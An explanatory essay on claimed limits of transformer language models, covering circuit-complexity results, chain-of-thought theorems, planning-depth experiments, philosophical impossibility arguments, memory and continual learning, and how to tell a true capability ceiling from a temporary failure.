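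Nobody has proved that TC<sup>0</sup> is as limited as it seems. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that it might even contain every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning within a number of steps equal to some fixed power of the input's length. Few complexity theorists expect this, but until someone rules it out, the most interesting limits on transformers depend on an unproven assumption.

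### Shuffling five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row, with a ball under one of them, and a list of shuffles gives the position each cup moves to. The first shuffle moves the cups in positions 1, 2 and 3 to positions 2, 3 and 1, and the next swaps the cups in positions 2 and 5. A ball that starts in position 1 moves to 2 and then to 5. Someone who follows the list one shuffle at a time only has to remember the current arrangement of the cups, which is one of only 120 possible.

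A transformer that has to answer immediately cannot work through the list this way if there are more shuffles than layers. It could instead combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for 1,000 shuffles and 20 for a million. Because the number of layers is fixed, a long enough list will still need more rounds than the transformer has layers.

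Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers has no method for the cups that always needs the same number of rounds, provided that TC<sup>0</sup> differs from NC<sup>1</sup>, as researchers widely believe. NC<sup>1</sup> is the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. The proof relies on a 1986 result by David Barrington, who showed how to translate any problem in NC<sup>1</sup> into a list of permutations of five objects. A fixed-depth method for the cups would therefore give one for every problem in NC<sup>1</sup>.

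How hard the task is depends on the number of cups. With two cups, the answer depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, so a network can count all the swaps at once and ignore their order. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) describes how shallow transformers can use shortcuts like this for many step-by-step processes, and identifies the hard cases as those algebraists call non-solvable. Permutations of three or four objects break down into simpler parts that allow shortcuts, but permutations of five do not. This is also why there is no general formula for solving fifth-degree equations.

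The task becomes easy if the network writes down each intermediate arrangement, because each pass then only has to apply one more shuffle to the last arrangement. Li and colleagues tested this by training small transformers on the task. The networks learned to do it well with written steps, but without them they mostly got about 20% of answers right, the same as guessing among five positions.

Written steps also give a network more information during training, which could have explained the difference. To test this, the researchers trained another version that had to predict the intermediate arrangements but never received them back as input, and it did not learn the task well. The benefit therefore came from being able to read the earlier results. This agrees with an older finding, which Li and colleagues cite, that a model told to write a row of dots before answering does no better than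 one that answers directly.

### How long the input has to be

The theorem shows that a transformer with a fixed number of layers will fail on some sufficiently long list, but not how long that list must be. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, worked out how long an input a given number of layers can handle by combining results in rounds. They considered regular languages, which cover any process that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads its input, such as tracking shuffled cups. They also considered the problem of determining whether two points in a network of links are connected.

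| Layers | Longest sequence for a regular language | Largest graph for connectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 107 tokens | 128 points |
| 80 | 440,000 tokens | 2.1 billion points |

These figures imply that every four extra layers double the sequence length a transformer can handle. At that rate, the 61 layers of the largest K2-Horizon model would be enough for about 16,000 tokens. The same theorem therefore sets a limit that is quite tight for a small model and hardly noticeable for a large one.

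Making a network wider is a poor substitute for making it deeper. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that to make up for a fixed number of layers, the width would have to grow faster than any power of the input's length. They also describe a transformer that repeats a block of its layers more times for longer inputs. It can recognise a regular language at any input length with the same weights, so a fairly small change to the architecture removes this limit without the model writing out intermediate steps.

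The theory describes what a transformer could do with the right weights, but training might not find those weights. In this case it seems to. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on hard regular languages, and the depth the models needed closely matched the depth the theory required. However, their proofs use an idealised form of attention, so the exact lengths in the table are estimates for real models.

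### What written steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how the number of steps a transformer may write before answering affects what it can compute. The results below come from that paper and from later work in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, with *n* as the length of the input.

| Steps written before the answer | What the transformer can solve |
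|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| About *n* | Every regular language, including the five cups |
| About *n*<sup>2</sup> | Also whether one point in a graph of one-way links leads to another |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything a computer can compute |

A logarithmic number of steps adds so little because there are few possible chains of that length. For an input of 1,000 tokens, log *n* is about 10. If each step is a 0 or a 1, there are only 1,024 chains, and a shallow circuit can check all of them at once. With 1,000 steps there are 2<sup>1000</sup> chains, far too many to check in parallel.

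The proof about written steps shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token the transformer writes records one move of the machine. The transformer finds the symbol at the machine's current position by using attention to look up what the machine wrote the last time it was there. It does not have to store the tape separately, because the written text contains the tape's complete history.

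Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that raising the number of steps to any power above 1 makes more problems solvable. For example, some problems can't be solved in about *n* steps but can be solved in about *n*<sup>1.01</sup>. Unlike the limit on the five cups, this result does not depend on an unproven assumption. It comes from a classical theorem that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. Directly comparing transformers with ordinary computers gives only a rough version of the result, in which the larger step limit is the ninth power of the smaller. Le and colleagues sharpened it by adding meaningless symbols to the input. If two nearby step limits allowed exactly the same problems to be solved, this padding would extend the equality to larger and larger limits until it contradicted the rough version.

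No fixed formula for the number of steps is enough for every problem, but the same is true of any computer. The amount of computation is a more practical concern. For an input of 1,000 tokens, a quadratic number of steps means generating about a million tokens, and Merrill and Sabharwal think that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably infeasible in many cases. Their constructions also use slightly non-standard layers, and the theorems don't guarantee that training will teach a model which steps to write.

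### Planning without written steps

Xu and colleagues' path-finding experiments, which asked models to name only the first step towards a goal, also test how far current models get in a single pass. The number of paths to choose from varied between two and ten. Since a correct guess is more likely when there are fewer paths, the researchers converted accuracy into a measure of skill:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

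Here *k* is the number of paths. Guessing gives a skill of 0 and perfect accuracy gives 1. With five paths, an accuracy of 60% is a skill of 0.5. A model passed at a given distance if, for at least one number of paths, it beat chance by a margin that luck would produce less than once in 100,000 tests.

| Model | Training problems at each setting | Greatest distance passed |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 8 layers | 100,000 | 3 |
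| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | None, only examples in the prompt | 7 |

The small transformer has 1.6 million weights and Qwen 3-32B has about 32 billion, some 20,000 times as many, yet the larger model reached only two steps further. The failures were also abrupt. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at five steps with two, three, five or ten paths, but at six steps it was never reliably better than chance. It also failed at five steps with four paths. Qwen 3-32B succeeded at five steps with four or five paths but failed with two, three or ten. These irregular results suggest that whether a model finds the method at all depends partly on luck in training.

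This pattern is hard to explain as a limit of the architecture. A graph with two paths of four steps has nine points, and Merrill and Sabharwal's construction handles the closely related problem of connectivity for 128 points with 32 layers. Xu and colleagues' small transformer still failed at four steps when they gave it 32 layers. They then taught the eight-layer network to write out the backward search and gradually removed the written steps during further training. After this training, it solved problems with two paths of six steps in a single pass.

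The title *The Depth Ceiling* is accurate if it refers to what models learn when trained only on final answers. Xu and colleagues do not claim that deeper planning in one pass is impossible. They think the difficulty could be useful for safety, since people could read a model's plans if it had to write them out. The evidence is weaker for the strongest models than for the small ones, because each result for GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 comes from 100 test problems and outside researchers cannot train GPT-5.4.

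### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

Some arguments, if correct, would set a limit on every possible computer, whatever its architecture. The philosopher John Lucas published the best known of these in 1961, and Roger Penrose developed it in two books before publicising the chess puzzle about a fortress.

1. Everything a given machine can prove follows from some formal system, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules.
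2. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that for any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, there is a true sentence that the system cannot prove.
3. A human mathematician can see that this sentence is true.
4. Therefore the mathematician's mind is not equivalent to that machine, or to any other.

The standard reply, which Hilary Putnam made in 1960, is that the third step is too strong. Gödel's theorem shows that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that conditional statement as well as a person can. To drop the "if", the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent. We have good reasons to believe that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, but a system that captured everything one person could ever prove would be so complicated that nobody could inspect it and be sure it contained no contradiction. Mathematicians have been wrong about much simpler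 systems. Gottlob Frege spent years building a foundation for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902.

The first step is also doubtful if the machine can make mistakes. A language model sometimes contradicts itself, so its assertions are not the output of a consistent formal system, and Gödel's theorem does not apply directly to them. A fallible machine might still do mathematics very well, as fallible people do.

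Lucas and Penrose's argument would also apply to humans if a computer could in principle simulate the physics of the brain. Penrose accepts this and concludes that the brain must use a physical process that no computer can simulate, probably one involving quantum gravity. There is no good evidence for such a process. Even if he were right, the argument would show only that a machine cannot prove certain sentences constructed to defeat it. It is hard to think of any ordinary intellectual work that requires proving them.

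Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They hold that general intelligence in a machine is mathematically impossible because people are complex systems whose behaviour no model we can make will capture. They also say that the environments people deal with are non-ergodic, which roughly means that past averages do not reliably predict the future. They dismiss rising benchmark scores as the result of contaminated training data, flawed tests and optimisation for the tests.

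Landgrebe and Smith's objections to benchmarks are often fair, but their main argument also needs the premise that a machine must accurately model human behaviour or the environment to match what people achieve. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without a model of him, and people act in markets and wars, sometimes well, without accurate models of them. If unpredictability alone made competent action impossible, it would rule out human intelligence too. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that living things cope by some means other than modelling, but they would then have to show that no machine could cope in the same way.

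### Learning human behaviour from examples

In 2024 Iris van Rooij and colleagues offered a proof that nobody can obtain a human-like system by training on examples of human behaviour. They accept that human thought might be a form of computation, but claim that the computation required for such training is intractable, meaning it grows too fast with the size of the problem to be feasible. They call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

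In their formal problem, the learner receives samples of situations paired with behaviours. It has to find a program *A*, no longer than some given length, that picks a suitable behaviour slightly more often than chance:

$$\Pr_{s}\big[A(s) \in B_s\big] \;\ge\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

*B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B<sub>s</sub>* contains those that suit the situation *s*. If 10 of 1,000 behaviours are suitable, choosing at random succeeds 1% of the time, and the program has to beat that by a margin ε. The margin may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than one over some fixed power of their length. The learner doesn't have to succeed every time. Because these requirements are so weak, a proof that meeting them is intractable would be a very strong result.

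The proof works by showing that anyone who could solve this problem could also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem complexity theorists already know to be intractable. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that this shows only that the problem is hard for an arbitrary distribution of situations and behaviours. Human behaviour is one particular distribution, and the proof gives no reason to think it is among the hard ones. Similarly, no program can shorten every possible file, but compression programs work well on English text because it is full of regularities.

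Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. A repair would need a definition of "human-like" precise enough to use in mathematics. It would also have to account for the particular learning system, because every architecture learns some patterns more easily than others. A system that learns human patterns easily may do well even if it fails on arbitrary ones. Human behaviour may still be too hard to learn, but van Rooij and colleagues have not shown that it is.

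Children learn much of their behaviour from examples, so a theorem that covered all learners would apply to them. Evolution gives children a great deal to start with, but it also found its solutions with limited resources, which shows that the task was feasible at least once. Language models are a more direct problem for the theorem because they learned from human text and choose suitable replies far more often than chance. That would be surprising if human conversation were as hard to learn as the worst cases in the proof.

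### Fixed weights, finite context and memory

Engineering objections are more modest and more convincing. LeCun argues that language models work within a fixed window of text and keep no lasting memory, and Sutton argues that they stop learning once developers release them. Bui (2025) goes further in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, arguing that current neural networks cannot produce general intelligence at any scale because they are "static function approximators" that cannot restructure themselves.

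Bui's description is accurate for one pass through a network, which maps inputs to outputs in a fixed way. But a computer's processor is also a fixed circuit, and it can run any program because it applies the same operations repeatedly to a changing memory. The theorems on chain of thought show that a transformer with fixed weights gains the same kind of power when it can read back its own output. So being static in Bui's sense doesn't prove that a network has a ceiling.

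Fixed weights do not prevent all learning either. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.4 could plan five steps ahead with no examples and seven when the prompt contained a few solved problems. The improvement disappears when the conversation ends, which is a serious handicap in a job where people learn over months.

Human amnesia gives some idea of how seriously a lack of lasting memory could limit an AI. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new facts and events. He still scored above average on intelligence tests and could follow a conversation, but he needed other people's care for the rest of his life. His case suggests that a system without lasting memory could be intelligent in some sense but unable to do much of the work that people do.

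Developers can try to give a model such memory by updating its weights as it works. The usual obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what the network learned before. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues trained a model to write its own study notes from a passage and then update its weights on them. Without access to the passage, the updated model answered 47% of questions about it correctly, up from about 33% before the update. But as the updates accumulated, the model gradually did worse on earlier passages. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues report better results in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026). In their method, a copy of the model that can see a worked example teaches a copy that can't. A single model learned several skills in turn this way without losing the earlier ones. That is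 still far less than a person learns over a working life, so forgetting has been reduced but not solved.

The alternative is to leave the weights alone and store information outside the model, which in theory removes the limit of a finite context. A model with a window of 256,000 tokens can be in only a finite number of states, so it is not equivalent to a Turing machine. With K2-Horizon's vocabulary, the number of states has about 1.4 million digits. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory also has a finite number of states, and nobody regards this as an important limit. In 2023 Dale Schuurmans showed that an existing Google language model, with its weights unchanged, could simulate any Turing machine if a simple program let it read from and write to an external memory.

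In practice, the model also has to find the right information at the right time. *Recursive Language Models* (2025), by Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab, describes one approach, in which software keeps a very long text outside the context window and the model writes code to search it, divide it into pieces and run copies of itself on them. This lets models work with inputs up to about a hundred times longer than their windows. It works best when the relevant facts are easy to look up. Notes are less useful for skills that are hard to put into words, such as the judgement an editor develops over years of work. Learning by changing the weights would matter most for those skills.

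In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) argues that no single advance of this kind will be enough. Bakshi lists 23 constraints on general intelligence, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and maintains that progress on one is not progress on the others. Bakshi admits that the list comes from a single example, human intelligence, and tries to keep only what any general intelligence would need. This is hard to do from one example, as de Groot's studies of chess players showed. The argument also doesn't establish a ceiling, since several advances together could satisfy constraints that no single one would. To Bakshi's credit, the paper includes five predictions and the results that would refute them.

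### What a theorem would have to supply

A theorem can set a ceiling on a system people use only if it covers the whole system. The limit on tracking five shuffled cups applies to a single pass through a fixed number of layers. It does not cover a model that writes out its steps, and a model that can run code can track a million shuffles with a short program.

The theorem would also have to hold at realistic sizes. A proof that a network must fail on some long enough input is of little interest if every such input is longer than anything the network will ever receive, as may be true of the 80-layer transformer. It is more useful to know how the number of layers, steps and training examples needed grows with the size of the problem, and how large those numbers are for the problems people care about.

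Finally, one of these theorems shows a limit on general intelligence only if general intelligence requires the task. Most of them are about giving the exact answer to every possible input, but people are often wrong and still count as intelligent. Most people could not follow a thousand shuffles of five cups in their heads. They would write down the arrangement after each shuffle, as the language model does. If people cannot do a task even with paper and plenty of time, a machine's failure at it cannot show that the machine falls short of human intelligence.

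No published theorem meets all of these conditions for current language models with written steps and tools. Theorems about smaller parts can still help people who build these systems. Suppose a company uses a transformer to track the state of a warehouse from a list of changes, and allows it 50 tokens of reasoning and no tools, however long the list gets. If TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> differ, then for some warehouses the transformer will eventually give wrong answers as the list grows, and retraining the same network will not prevent this. The company would have to allow more reasoning for longer lists, add layers, or let the model run a program.

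## Evidence that would tell a ceiling from a temporary failure

A system that fails at a task today may have reached a ceiling, or it may only need more training, more computing power or a better design. The failure is expected under both explanations, so it does little to show which is right. Useful evidence is a result that is much more likely under one explanation than under the other.

### How much a failure should count

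Suppose a critic claims that a certain kind of model can never do a certain task, and we give the claim even odds. The percentages in this example are invented. If there is a ceiling, today's model will almost certainly fail, say with a probability of 95%, which leaves a little room for a faulty test. If there is no ceiling, the model may well fail anyway because the task is hard, say with a probability of 70%. By Bayes' rule, the failure multiplies the odds by the ratio of these numbers:

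$$\frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \frac{0.95}{0.70} \approx 1.36$$

Odds of 1.36 to 1 are a probability of 58%, so the failure has hardly changed anything.

Suppose the critic also predicts that the failure will persist with ten times the resources and get worse as a particular variable increases, such as the number of steps in the problem. Someone then builds the larger system and tests it.

| Result with ten times the resources | Probability if there is a ceiling | Probability if there is none | Probability of a ceiling afterwards |
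|---|---|---|---|
| The failure persists and grows with the named variable | 80% | 10% | 92% |
| Something in between | 18% | 40% | 38% |
| The system solves the task | 2% | 50% | 5% |

The last row allows a 2% chance of success despite a ceiling because an apparent solution may turn out to be a memorised answer.

Most of the first result's strength as evidence comes from naming the variable beforehand. Someone who studies the failures afterwards can usually find something they increase with, whether or not there is a ceiling. If the chance of finding such a pattern without a ceiling were 60% instead of 10%, the same result would raise the probability only to 64%. The final probability also depends on the initial one, so a reader who gave the claim 10% at the outset would end at 55% after the original failure and the confirmed prediction. The reader also can't multiply the odds again for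 every repetition, because three models trained on similar text may fail at the same puzzle for the same reason.

Researchers can get stronger evidence than a single failure in five main ways. They can measure how performance changes as resources grow, alter a task so that memorised answers fail, change one part of the mechanism, predict a pattern of failures from the mechanism, or inspect the system's internal process.

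### The shape of the curve

If performance levels off while resources keep growing, a ceiling becomes more plausible. Marín (2025) reports this pattern in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* for two old families of open models, OPT and Pythia. The largest OPT model tested had 30 billion weights, 240 times as many as the smallest. Across that range, accuracy on multiple-choice mathematics questions from MMLU, a widely used benchmark, stayed between 19.2% and 20.4%. The larger models did improve in other ways, as prediction error fell by 31% and accuracy at arithmetic rose from 2.4% to 31%.

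However, each question had four options, so random guessing would score 25%. A flat curve at or below chance may be a floor, meaning that the models have not begun to do the task and their scores don't show how well they would do it once they began. Models of every size would also get the same score if they all picked the same letter every time.

The numbers are uncertain. For an experiment on attention, the paper reports MMLU scores of 50% and about 44% for two of the same OPT models, without explaining the difference. Those scores could come from as few as 16 questions, whereas the main test used 250.

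Marín describes the findings as "scaling limitations in specific implementations, not paradigm failures", which is more cautious than the paper's title suggests, and leaves open whether they apply to other models. The experiments date from January 2024 and varied only model size, so they cannot show what better training would have done. Later transformers, also pre-trained to predict the next token, have scored far higher, so whatever limited OPT and Pythia was not a ceiling on that approach.

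All-or-nothing scoring can also make steady improvement look like a flat line. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and earns credit only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete the task about 1% of the time. At 95% per step it will succeed 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82%. Counting only completed tasks would show almost no progress for a long time and then a sudden jump. Scoring the individual steps too would reveal the improvement earlier.

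### Problems a model cannot remember

A rising curve can mislead too, if the model is only remembering more answers. Researchers can check for this by changing the details of a problem while keeping the same method of solution. A model that then fails may have had no general method, and its earlier progress is a poor guide to how it will do on new problems.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that models did worse on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition than on the 2024 one, although human contestants did better in 2025. The 2024 questions had been online for longer, so they may have been in the models' training data.

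This kind of test misleads when the alteration makes the problem harder for some other reason. Longer numbers require more calculation, and unfamiliar wording can confuse people too. A fair comparison needs evidence that the new version is about as difficult as the old one, such as the human scores in the AIME case. Even then, two competitions differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of memory. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple therefore used puzzles whose size they could change without changing the rules.

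### A collapse on puzzles

One of their four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk may move at a time, and no disk may rest on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. In another, River Crossing, several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. The other two puzzles involved jumping checkers and stacking blocks.

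The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared models that write long chains of thought with closely related versions that do not, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its extended reasoning on and off. They took 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size. The versions without long reasoning did as well or better on small puzzles, while the reasoning versions did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to about zero for both.

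Two findings suggested that the collapse was more than ordinary difficulty. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room left to write more. The models also failed at about the same size of Tower of Hanoi puzzle when the prompt included the algorithm for solving it. The researchers concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

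*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) blamed the test instead. Each move takes about ten tokens to write, so the solution for 13 disks takes about 82,000, more than the 64,000 the researchers allowed. Some models wrote that they were stopping to avoid making the answer too long. The more damaging objection was that the original study included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution.

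Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one, although Lawsen admits there were too few trials for firm conclusions.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible crossings and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They kept their main conclusion because accuracy had already collapsed on smaller puzzles. A solution for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, and the models typically made their first wrong move around move 40. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the token limit, and suggests that the models misjudge how much they can write. Such a misjudgment might explain why a list of moves stops early, but not why it includes an illegal move near the beginning.

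They rejected the test that asked for a program because the code for this puzzle is probably in the training data. That is a fair reason to doubt that writing the code requires much reasoning, but the two sides were partly arguing about different systems, one with tools and one without.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection about length. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, for only a few moves at a time, and started each request from the position the model had reached. In ten attempts at each size, the model still struggled at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

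The River Crossing results changed a lot once the impossible versions were removed. Gemini 2.5 Pro could get 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four. This is easier than it sounds, because one pair can ferry the others over one pair at a time, repeating the same two trips for 197 crossings. The model struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where very few sequences of moves work.

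Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves, which is evidence against the number of moves being the cause of failure. Shojaee and colleagues suggest this is because River Crossing solutions are rarer on the web. A puzzle may also be hard when many legal moves lead to a dead end. Either explanation could be right, but both came after the results.

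The rerun makes it harder to attribute the Tower of Hanoi failure to output length. But all the models in this dispute were released in the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the experiments do not show whether the failure persists after a large increase in resources. The Tower of Hanoi failure is therefore much more like the failure that moved the odds to 58% than the one that moved them to 92%.

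### Orbits without gravity

Researchers can also change one part of a system, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the failure disappears. A good example began with *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law of gravity. Kepler had worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also governs falling objects and tides.

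Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the positions in our solar system. Its force predictions were poor, although a network that already relied on Newton's law should have needed few examples to learn the task.

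The researchers next trained it on forces from thousands of simulated solar systems, and had software search for the formula that best described its predictions. The correct formula is

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. For five different samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, all wrong. One used the cosine of a cosine of a single mass and left out distance altogether. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the right law every time, so the examples contained enough information.

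Three commercial language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also did badly at a smaller version of the task. They had ten known forces for each of five solar systems, but were not told that the numbers were forces. Models like these can recite Newton's law, so they probably had trouble recognising that it applied.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, asked which part of the first experiment was responsible for the failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so the network had to learn from scratch which intervals were neighbours, and did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added random errors to the positions during training so that the network would learn to cope with its own small mistakes.

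These changes gave accurate predictions, but the network still worked more like Kepler than Newton. The researchers could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly from the network's internal activity, with an R² of about 0.998, and the force less well, at about 0.9. When they gave the network only the last two positions instead of the last 100, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

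The original failure was therefore not good evidence of a ceiling on transformers, because it depended on how the researchers presented the data and how much of each orbit the network was given. The comparison also suggests why prediction alone did not lead to Newton's law. Networks given more of the orbit predicted it more accurately, so a training objective that rewards accurate prediction favours fitting an ellipse.

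A repair can mislead by supplying the answer. Liu and colleagues tried two positions because they knew that two successive positions are enough to determine the next in Newton's mechanics, which someone investigating an unknown law would not have known. They also made the problem easier by using the same strength of gravity for every orbit, so that the force depended only on the planet's position. Being able to read the force inside a network is also weaker evidence than seeing the network apply it to a new task, the ability Vafa and colleagues tested.

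### Predicting where a system will fail

Knowing a system's mechanism can help us predict which mistakes it will make, as well as how many. McCoy and colleagues predicted from the training objective that unlikely messages would be harder to decode, then tested this in a cipher experiment. Confirming such a prediction is strong evidence for the proposed mechanism when other explanations would not lead us to expect the same pattern.

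Vafa and colleagues did something similar with Othello. Two different boards can allow the same legal moves, so telling them apart does little to help a network predict the next move. If this explains the network's errors, the network should confuse such boards more often than boards with different legal moves. They measured how well networks separated different boards when learning new tasks, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The transformer scored 0.46 for boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for the others. Four networks of other designs showed a gap in the same direction, which suggests that the training objective causes it rather than the architecture.

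The researchers proposed this explanation after finding that the networks did poorly, so it is less impressive than a prediction made beforehand. It also doesn't establish a ceiling. When they trained the transformer further to judge which colour had more discs on the board, it was right 96% of the time. The same network without the earlier Othello training reached only 75%. The Othello-trained network had learned much of the board, and further training could make use of that.

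A prediction that fails is informative too. LeCun's formula for compounding errors assumes that each token has the same independent chance of going wrong. If we apply this assumption to moves, and suppose that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solves the five-disk Tower of Hanoi 98% of the time, it should solve the eight-disk version with probability

$$0.98^{255/31} \approx 0.85$$

Almost all the eight-disk solutions in the model's written reasoning were wrong. It made its first mistake within 50 moves with 12 disks, but got through more than 100 moves with ten. These results do not fit a constant error rate. Each move seems to be harder in larger puzzles, perhaps because there are more disks to track.

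Randomness in the choice of tokens was not the main cause either. When Shojaee and colleagues removed that randomness from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, it solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18% under the usual randomness.

### Looking inside

Inspection can show whether a system has a general method or a collection of special cases, as it did for the small network that learned clock arithmetic. For the puzzles, Shojaee and colleagues used their simulator to check every solution that Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried in its written reasoning. On easy puzzles, the model often found the right answer early and then explored wrong ones. On harder puzzles, it found the right answer late. Past the point of collapse it never found the right answer, so it was not failing by miscopying a correct solution into its final answer. But written reasoning may leave out much of the computation that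 produces an answer, so these checks do not identify the cause of the collapse.

As with Othello-GPT, a probe may read information that the network does not use. It also finds only what researchers look for, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. If a search finds no force law, it may have missed it, or the network may be using an unfamiliar but equally good method.

Inspection is better at showing that a network has an ability than that it lacks one. Even a complete account of how one trained network works would not establish a ceiling for its architecture, because training the same architecture differently could produce a different process.

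### What each side should name in advance

Anyone who claims there is a ceiling should name a task, a mechanism and a range of resources. *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a workshop report by Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), hypothesises that a system needs a body to be generally intelligent. Its evidence is that the only agreed examples of general intelligence, humans and animals, have bodies. It also suggests that having a body may separate "actual" general intelligence from the "simulated" kind that language models may already show. As it stands, the hypothesis doesn't specify anything a system without a body would fail to do, so no test of such a system could count against it. Bakshi's five predictions are better because each names a family of benchmarks that could test it.

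Those who judge systems only by behaviour should also say which persistent failure would change their minds. It is sometimes reasonable to answer a failure by asking for a better prompt, a larger model or another year, since Firestone's examples and the impossible river crossings show how easily a bad test can hide an ability. But if they answer every failure this way, no evidence could refute their claim.

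A critic might predict that transformer language models that write out their moves but cannot run code will solve fewer than 10% of 12-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles. The prediction would cover models trained with up to 100 times the computation used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The shortest solution takes 4,095 moves, or about 41,000 tokens, so the models would need an output limit well above that. A defender might agree to accept a practical limit if models across that range stayed below 10%, even after training on smaller puzzles and serious attempts to find a better prompt. If one of the models solved most of the puzzles, the critic would have to give up the claim.

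Even a confirmed limit on this task would be weak evidence about general intelligence, since few jobs require anyone to make 4,095 moves without a mistake and without using a computer.

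## How predicted ceilings have fared

Critics have been predicting limits on neural networks for long enough that some of their predictions can now be checked. A fair check requires each prediction's date and original wording, because people on both sides tend to remember these claims as broader than they were.

### Six forecasts

Chollet made an early prediction of a ceiling in 2019, when he introduced ARC in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet wrote that ARC "does not appear to be approachable by any existing machine learning technique", including deep learning. He reasoned that these techniques need many examples of a task, but each puzzle gives only a few. The test puzzles also follow different rules from the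 training puzzles.

For five years Chollet was largely right about language models. GPT-3 solved none of the ARC puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation. OpenAI had trained o3 with reinforcement learning to reason at length and included public ARC puzzles in its training data. The best models now score 98.5%, according to the *Results* table kept by ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the tests.

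LeCun made a more specific forecast on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. He said that no text explains that pushing a table also moves the objects on it, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text was "never gonna learn about this". GPT-4 came out fourteen months later, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that it reasoned about such things easily. GPT-4 could also take images as input, so its success alone doesn't fully refute LeCun, but models trained only on text now answer the question too. He wrongly assumed that text can convey a fact only if someone states it explicitly. People rarely explain that objects move with the surface under them, but they often write about drinks sliding off trays and luggage arriving with the trolley.

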